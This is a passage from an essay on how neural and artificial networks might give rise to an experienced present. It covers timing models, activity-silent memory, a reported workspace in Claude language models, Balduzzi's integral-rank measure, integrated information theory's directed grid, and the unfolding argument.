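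de Jong, Voelker and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Neurocomputational Model of Prospective and Retrospective Timing*, explain both effects with one memory. Their network uses the Legendre memory described earlier as a rolling window on its recent input.

In prospective timing, the network receives a constant "timing" signal along with the stimuli and stores it in the same window. It estimates a duration by adding up the timing signal in that window. In retrospective timing, the network receives no timing signal, so it adds up the record of the stimuli instead.

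A simplified example shows how one change can push the two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose the timing signal has a strength of 1 and a continuous stream of stimuli has a strength of 0.5. The two signals use perpendicular directions of activity, so their combined strength is √(1² + 0.5²), or 1.12. If the network can't hold a total strength above 1, it has to scale both signals down, and the timing signal falls to 0.89. Over ten seconds it adds up to 8.9. A harder task makes the person attend more closely to the stimuli, which raises their strength to 1. The combined strength before scaling is now 1.41, so the timing signal falls to 0.71 and adds up to 7.1, which makes the prospective estimate shorter.

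In the retrospective case, the window contains only the stimuli. Their total over ten seconds is 5 in the easy task and 10 in the hard one, so the estimate is longer for the hard task. In both cases, only the amount of attention the stimuli received changed.

The same competition explains why timing harms performance on other tasks, since the timing signal also weakens the record of the stimuli. The model can also explain the effect of interruptions. If animals have learned to respond after a tone has lasted a certain time, a gap in the tone often makes them respond late. In the model, the gap leaves part of the window empty, so the total takes longer to reach the level that triggers a response.

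de Jong and colleagues stress that their network does more than go through a series of states. At each moment it represents a sequence of stimuli on a timeline, and a stimulus's place on that timeline doesn't depend on how strong its trace is. This is very close to what the functional proposal requires. It is also the kind of content that Husserl's retentional model calls for, although the network was built to explain judgements of duration and not the experience of a present.

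But the length of the window depends on the task. De Jong and colleagues set it to ten seconds when the network had to produce a ten-second interval. A longer window covers more of the past in less detail, because the network has the same number of units to describe it. If this window were the specious present, preparing to wait ten seconds would stretch the present to ten seconds and make everything in it vaguer. James might have accepted that, since he allowed the present to vary. But if the experienced moment has a roughly constant limit, the window must be a memory, and only its most recent part belongs to the experienced moment.

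### Memory without continued firing

The brain may also hold items in memory without continued firing, which researchers call activity-silent memory. In a 2008 model by Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks, a burst of firing leaves extra calcium at a neuron's outgoing connections, which strengthens them for about a second. The neurons can then fall silent. If a general signal later excites the whole population, the neurons with strengthened connections fire together again and restore the item.

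The difficulty for the functional proposal is deciding what counts as "ready". A silent item can guide action only after something reactivates it. If silent items count as part of the specious present, a complete record of which neurons were firing at some moment could leave out part of what the person was experiencing. If they don't count, many items in working memory lie outside the specious present until the person thinks of them.

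A silent trace could carry some information about how long ago an event happened, because the strengthened connections gradually return to normal. But the strength of one connection, like the activity of a single decaying unit, can be the same for a recent weak event and an older intense one.

### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the company's Claude models have something like a global workspace. They looked for patterns of internal activity that the model could put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they found the direction of activity that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They use the term "J-space" for the space of activity patterns that can be made by combining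 a few of these directions.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but the model uses it to reason. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-space contained "spider", a word that appeared in neither the text nor the answer. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. But the model could still continue a Spanish passage in Spanish after the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare this division to the difference between thoughts that people can report and processing that they can't. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

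Researchers measured how much the J-space holds by giving the model lists of 80 words and checking which words the J-space contained after each comma. When the words were unrelated, it held about six of those read so far, counting all layers together, but only one or two in any single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. Dehaene and Naccache at first thought its capacity was much larger than that of human working memory, because about 25 directions are usually active at once, but many of those directions turned out to represent the same idea.

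These results show which words the J-space contains, but not whether it records their order. In a list of unrelated words, a word's presence at least suggests that the model read it recently. This clue disappears when the words are related. After the model had read only a few animal names, the J-space contained nearly all the animals on the list, including ones the model had not reached yet. "Shark" could therefore be there because the model had just read it, had read it 20 words earlier, or had read the names of other animals. A specious present has to distinguish what has just happened from what might come next.

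As the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its results appeared in the J-space in order, with 21 in earlier layers, then 42 and finally 49. But nothing in the experiment shows that the model represented 21 as having come before 42.

The J-space can contain information about progress and distance if the task calls for it. When the model counted to five, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared there. A more informative test used text of fixed line width. When the model only had to continue the text, no character count appeared in the J-space, although other parts of the network track that count to place line breaks. The count did appear when the researchers asked how long the line was. Changing the count in the J-space from the forties to the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65, but the same kind of change did not affect where the model broke its lines. So a measure of how far back an event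 lies can enter the J-space on request, as a number that the model can report. This is closer to working out how long ago a note sounded than to hearing it as just past.

Claude may not need to keep order in its workspace, because attention lets it look back at earlier parts of the text. This makes the functional proposal hard to apply. If information counts as ready whenever the model can look it up, Claude's specious present would include the entire conversation, in order. If only the contents of the J-space count, its specious present would be a handful of ideas with no known order. Neither resembles the few seconds that people seem to take in at once.

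Dehaene and Naccache conclude that Claude's sense of time is probably very different from a person's, because all earlier tokens are equally available to it. Some ways of coding position favour recent tokens, so "equally" is a little too strong, but even a distant token does not fade as a human memory does. They also note that the brain keeps its workspace active through loops. The J-space can influence later steps only through the stored results that attention retrieves and the words the model writes.

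At their suggestion, the Anthropic team began to test whether the J-space helps Claude connect events across a gap. In the test, the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". The number of words in between varies. In preliminary results, removing the contents of the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were next to each other.

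This resembles the conditioning experiments in which people need awareness to connect two stimuli across a delay. But the task only requires the model to retain that "violin" occurred, not when. A test of order could begin with two words, with "violin, lamp" leading to "river" and "lamp, violin" leading to "stone". If removing the contents of the J-space made the model mix up the endings while it could still name both opening words, that would be evidence that the workspace represents order as well as content.

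## Can the length of a network's present be measured?

A network's memory span can change with the task, so measuring it does not give the network's present a definite length. There are two proposals for deriving the length from how a system's parts affect one another. In *Differential Functionalism*, Balduzzi (2026) measures how strongly inputs from different times remain tied together in a system's outputs. Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from the properties of experience and uses them to work out what kind of physical system could have them. It locates the present in the connections between neurons.

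### A table of sensitivities

Balduzzi starts from a Jacobian, a table that shows how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Take a leaky unit that keeps half its activity from one step to the next, and follow it for two steps. A small change to the first input changes the first output by the same amount and the second output by half as much. A change to the second input affects only the second output. With a row for each output and a column for each input, the table is

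1  0
0.5  1

Balduzzi calculates two numbers from such a table. Transparency is roughly the number of independent changes in the input that get through to the output. Mathematically, any table splits into independent patterns of change, each transmitted with some strength σ, and transparency is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

It equals the number of patterns if all are equally strong, and 1 if only one gets through. For the leaky unit it is 1.65.

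Integrity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how hard it is to split the table's inputs and outputs into two groups that don't affect each other. Balduzzi calculates it by ignoring minus signs, dividing each entry by the square root of the product of its row and column totals, and subtracting the second-largest σ of the new table from 1. The leaky unit's integrity is 0.33. The product of the two numbers, which Balduzzi calls integral rank, is 0.55.

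### Why neither fast nor slow decay does best

Over 12 steps, a network with no memory has a transparency of 12, because each input changes only its own output. Its integrity is 0, because the table splits into 12 separate instants, so its score is also 0.

At the other extreme is a unit that adds up its inputs without any fading. Every input affects all later outputs, which raises the integrity to 0.5. But the outputs are running totals, so consecutive outputs differ by only one input. Transparency falls to 1.49, and the score is about 0.75. A unit with a single decay rate scores best somewhere between these extremes, at 0.85 according to Balduzzi.

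When Balduzzi added six moving averages of the same input, each with a different decay rate, the best score over 12 steps rose to about 1.4. The fast averages keep the latest input distinct from earlier ones, and the slow averages link it to inputs from many steps ago.

To find the length of the present, Balduzzi scores stretches of different lengths and looks for one that scores higher than slightly shorter or longer stretches. It must also score above 1, which is always the score of a single moment. With one decay rate, stretches of several steps score below 1, so the present is instantaneous by this rule. With six decay rates, whose time constants range from about half a step to 50 steps, the present lasts 155 steps, about three times the longest time constant.

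If the same ratio held in a brain, a present of three seconds would require a slowest time constant of about one second. Many neurons are slow enough, but a neuron in the entorhinal cortex with a time constant of four minutes would stretch the present to about 12 minutes. Balduzzi would need to show that the theory's boundaries for the brain exclude such neurons.

### From the score to experience

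The link between the score and experience is a hypothesis. Balduzzi assumes that experience registers differences to the extent that they have effects, and that it extends as far as interactions connect. Six leaking capacitors could produce the same moving averages and would get the same score, so a score above 1 is not evidence that anything is experiencing a present. This doesn't refute the theory, which aims to describe how a system's experience would be structured if it had any.

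As with van Gelder's account of retention, the score doesn't depend on whether the system treats the past *as past*. An early sound that merely makes a later one seem louder could contribute to the score as much as a sound the listener hears as having just ended.

Multiplying every sensitivity by the same number leaves the score unchanged, so very faint influences from the past count as much as strong ones if they have the same pattern. Balduzzi therefore proposes comparing integrity in real brains with the level that noise alone would produce.

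It would count against the theory if experience changed after a disturbance that, according to the Jacobian, has no effect, or if a person's reports remained unified across both halves of the brain after every pathway between the halves had stopped working. Balduzzi also predicts that if researchers stimulate one part of the brain and record responses elsewhere, the responses will stay connected over a shorter range of delays in dreamless sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking.

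This last prediction is testable with existing methods, but confirming it would not show that the theory is right about the length of the present, because many theories expect brain activity to become less connected when people lose consciousness. A more specific test would check whether, among people who are awake, those with slower brain responses experience a longer present. Researchers would first have to agree on how to measure the experienced present, and behavioural estimates of its length range from a fraction of a second to many seconds.

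### A present in a row of seven units

In IIT, φ measures how much information a system's current state carries about its own previous and next states, beyond what its separate parts carry. A system is conscious, according to IIT, only if its φ is higher than that of every system that overlaps with it (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026, *Integrated information theory*). The content of the experience depends on which groups of units affect which others, a pattern known in IIT as the cause–effect structure.

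*Why does time feel the way it does?* (Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi, 2024) uses this theory to explain why time seems to flow. Its model is a row of seven units, a to g, called a directed grid. Each unit connects to the neighbour on one side with strength 0.6, to the neighbour on the other with strength 0.1, and to itself with strength 0.3. As each sound passes along a delay line outside the conscious system, the line switches the matching units of the grid on or off.

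Each state of the grid lasts about 30 milliseconds. The latest sound is at g and the oldest at a, so the seven units hold a record of about 210 milliseconds. If only d and g are on, one tone is sounding now and another sounded about 90 milliseconds earlier.

So far, this is an ordinary input window. Comolatti and colleagues attribute the feeling of flow to the unequal connections between the grid's units. The units can form 127 groups of one or more, and 79 of these have causes and effects that cannot be reduced to those of smaller parts. Nearly a third of the 79 consist of neighbouring units, and the researchers identify these groups with the moments in an experience.

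For example, the group c-d-e-f has its cause in d-e-f, towards the present end, and its effect in c-d-e, towards the past end. The moment therefore points from "now" to "then". Groups also overlap and combine, as moments seem to: b-c-d-e and c-d-e-f share c-d-e and together make up b-c-d-e-f. If the connections were equally strong in both directions, the causes and effects would coincide, and IIT would associate the grid with the experience of space.

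On this account, the flow of time is a structure that exists all at once in a single 30-millisecond state. Nothing has to move for time to seem to flow, and time can flow even in silence because inactive units still belong to the structure. The account therefore resembles Husserl's retentional model, although a new experience replaces each one within a fraction of a second, as in the cinematic model.

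*Time consciousness* (Kent and Wittmann, 2021) argues that IIT's moments of about 100 milliseconds are too short for an experienced present. Comolatti and colleagues' account partly answers this criticism, because a 30-millisecond state can represent three seconds. But they chose 210 milliseconds for convenience and have not shown that a brain contains a grid long enough to cover several seconds.

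### Predictions about the grid

If each unit holds 30 milliseconds, the length of the present should be proportional to the number of units in the row. A three-second present would need about 100 units. Comolatti and colleagues also predict that artificially activating a unit near the present end of the row would make a person hear a sound as happening now, while activating one near the past end would make the sound seem to have happened earlier.

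Other theories also make the second prediction. In Grush's model, activating the brain's estimate for 100 milliseconds ago should also make an event seem earlier. A positive result would therefore support the idea of a timeline in the brain, but it wouldn't show that IIT explains how time feels.

A more distinctive prediction of IIT is that changing the strength of the connections in the grid can change how time feels even if the activity stays the same. In the model, the delay line can switch the units on and off by itself, so an experimenter could cut the connections between neighbouring units without changing which units are active. IIT implies that the melody would then no longer seem to flow.

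It is hard to see how anyone could confirm this. The parts of the brain that control speech would receive the same signals as before, so the person would describe the melody the same way.

Researchers would also have to find the grid. Comolatti and colleagues suggest looking in areas that process sound, speech and music, but acknowledge that little is known about whether such grids exist. It would count against the account if researchers found the relevant areas and the wiring there had no consistent direction, or if people consistently heard stimulation at the grid's past end as happening now.

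### Feedforward systems

Under IIT, every feedforward network has a φ of zero. *Consciousness* (2014) explains that such a network gets its input from outside and its output never feeds back into it, so it has no causes or effects within itself. According to the theory, a feedforward network could therefore report which of two sounds came first without experiencing either.

Balduzzi's measure can give a feedforward network a score above zero. Balduzzi's diagrams show a unit at one moment and the same unit at the next as two separate points, so even a recurrent network's diagram has no loops. The score depends on whether an input at one time affects an output at another.

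A feedforward network that receives one frame at a time still has only an instantaneous present. But a feedforward network with a window of several hundred steps and suitable weights could replace the six moving averages. Its outputs would be almost the same for any input, so its table of sensitivities would be too, and the rule should again select a present of about 155 steps.

The theories also give different results for the original version with six leaky units. Each unit feeds back only to itself, so cutting the group into six separate parts would lose nothing. The group would therefore not count as one system under IIT, although Balduzzi's rule gives it an extended present.

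### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turn the possibility of such replacements into an objection to IIT and to any other theory that identifies consciousness with a particular pattern of connections. A leaky unit shows how unfolding works. If it starts at zero and keeps half its activity at each step, its activity after three inputs is

x₃ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₁.

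A feedforward unit with a three-step window and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 gives the same answer. More complicated recurrent networks also have feedforward counterparts, though these may need many more units. The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that ultimately rely on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system that produces the same outputs from the same inputs.
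3. No experiment can distinguish the two systems unless it looks at their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance which internal workings indicate consciousness, because that is what they are trying to discover.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that such theories are either false or unscientific. If a theory accepts that the feedforward system could be conscious, it is wrong about the connections, and if it denies this, no experiment could show that it is right.

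They imagine a surgeon who replaces the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person still says the rain sounds like music. IIT implies that this person's experience of sound has changed or disappeared, but nothing they say or do could reveal it.

The argument also works in the other direction. An engineer could add a recurrent device with a very high φ to an unconscious feedforward network, then add layers that cancel the device's effect on the output. According to IIT, the new system would be conscious, even though it would behave exactly as before.

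In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks whose output probabilities are exactly the same two steps after any input. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units with a φ of 0.28 bits, and the other is a feedforward chain with a φ of zero. Trials that only set the input and read that output could never tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit would be expected to give odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

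An experimenter can therefore discover which system has the loops. The dispute is about whether that discovery would be evidence about consciousness.

### Replies to the argument

Defenders of IIT accept that the two systems behave alike. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that count coins in the same way but have different cause–effect structures. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) objects that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults know from their own case that their reports go with experiences. Nobody has this reason to trust the reports of a feedforward replacement, so its reports cannot refute a theory that was tested on people.

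In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that IIT undermines this defence. If the same reports could occur with a different experience or none, the experience does not explain them. But IIT's own starting points come from what people report about their experience.

Other critics reject the fourth premise. Scientists could test a theory on people, whose reports they have reason to trust, and then use brain measurements to judge systems whose reports are less trustworthy. Medicine already does something similar. Barrett and colleagues describe a test in which researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is. The response is less varied in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and doctors have used the test to assess brain-injured patients who cannot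 respond.

This is a reasonable way to extend a theory, but it doesn't show that the connections themselves matter. Doerig and colleagues point out that recurrent wiring can perform the same functions with fewer neurons, which is useful because space in the skull is limited. Recurrence could therefore accompany consciousness in people without being necessary for it. Barrett and colleagues add that the magnetic test supports other theories as well as IIT.

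*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) proposes a stricter rule for any measure of consciousness. If two systems go through their states in the same pattern, both should get the same score, however they are wired. IIT breaks this rule by design, because under IIT consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it does.

The unfolding argument shows that success at ordering sounds or estimating intervals cannot rule out an experienced present in a feedforward system, though it does not prove that such a system can have one. IIT's conclusion about feedforward systems must rest on its starting assumptions, which the evidence about timing does not require.

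The argument mostly doesn't apply to Balduzzi's measure of the present, because the measure depends on how outputs respond to inputs, and a perfect feedforward copy would have the same input-output table. But the theory also uses systems' internal parameters to draw boundaries around them, and it treats different hardware differently. Those parts of the theory could still imply that two systems with identical behaviour have different experiences.

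### Choosing the steps and the boundaries

Both theories require a definition of what counts as a unit and how long a step lasts. Balduzzi leaves this to the researcher, who should choose the level of detail that suits the subject, such as neurons for human behaviour. The boundary of the system then follows from the rule that small changes to it should not raise the score. A different level of detail might give a different boundary and a different present.

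IIT's stricter rule is to use whichever units, time steps and states give the highest φ. In principle, this would settle how long each experienced instant lasts. However, Barrett and colleagues say nobody has worked out how to find this maximum for a real physical system.

Barrett and colleagues also describe a deeper problem, which is that calculating φ requires the probability of each possible next state given only the present one. If a researcher records only spikes, the present state is not enough when a neuron's next spike also depends on calcium that earlier spikes let in. They conclude that φ is not well defined for brains, at least as researchers usually model them. This is awkward for a theory of the experienced present because the difficulty comes from traces of the past.

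Incomplete recordings can leave φ uncertain even in tiny networks. He and colleagues found that if one of four units went unrecorded, the same data could be compatible with any φ from 0 to 1.13 bits. Researchers have applied an earlier version of the theory to recordings from fly brains and found that φ fell under anaesthesia, as IIT predicts. But *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* acknowledges that this earlier work did not fully apply the theory's rule for finding the conscious system, because checking every possible group of parts quickly becomes impractical.

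Comolatti and colleagues avoid these problems by assuming that their grid belongs to a larger conscious system. Their calculation therefore shows what structure such a grid would have, but not that any grid in a brain is part of someone's experience.

### What the theories imply for artificial networks

According to IIT, the program a computer runs makes no difference to whether the computer is conscious. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that an ordinary computer would probably break down into many small parts with little causal structure. A recurrent network on such a machine would have no more of an experienced present than a feedforward one. But a silicon brain with physical connections very like those of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as a person.

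In Balduzzi's theory, the length of the present depends more on the network's design. A recurrent network with a single decay rate would have an instantaneous present, while a network with a range of rates could have an extended one. Some recent language models have units with time constants of up to 4,096 tokens. If the ratio of about three held for them, their present would cover more than 12,000 tokens, enough for a long article. That seems much closer to the span of a memory than to the few seconds in which a person hears a tune.

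Hardware also matters in Balduzzi's theory. A computer stores a number by keeping it isolated until the processor needs it, and Balduzzi argues that in the meantime the number adds nothing to the system's present, like a notebook that stays in its owner's pocket. Computers also split large calculations into thousands of small pieces that the hardware handles separately. The pieces form one connected system over a period long enough to cover the whole calculation, but they have an integrity of zero over shorter periods. The same network on the same chip could therefore have an extended present at one time scale and none at another, and Balduzzi's theory doesn't give a rule for choosing the time scale.
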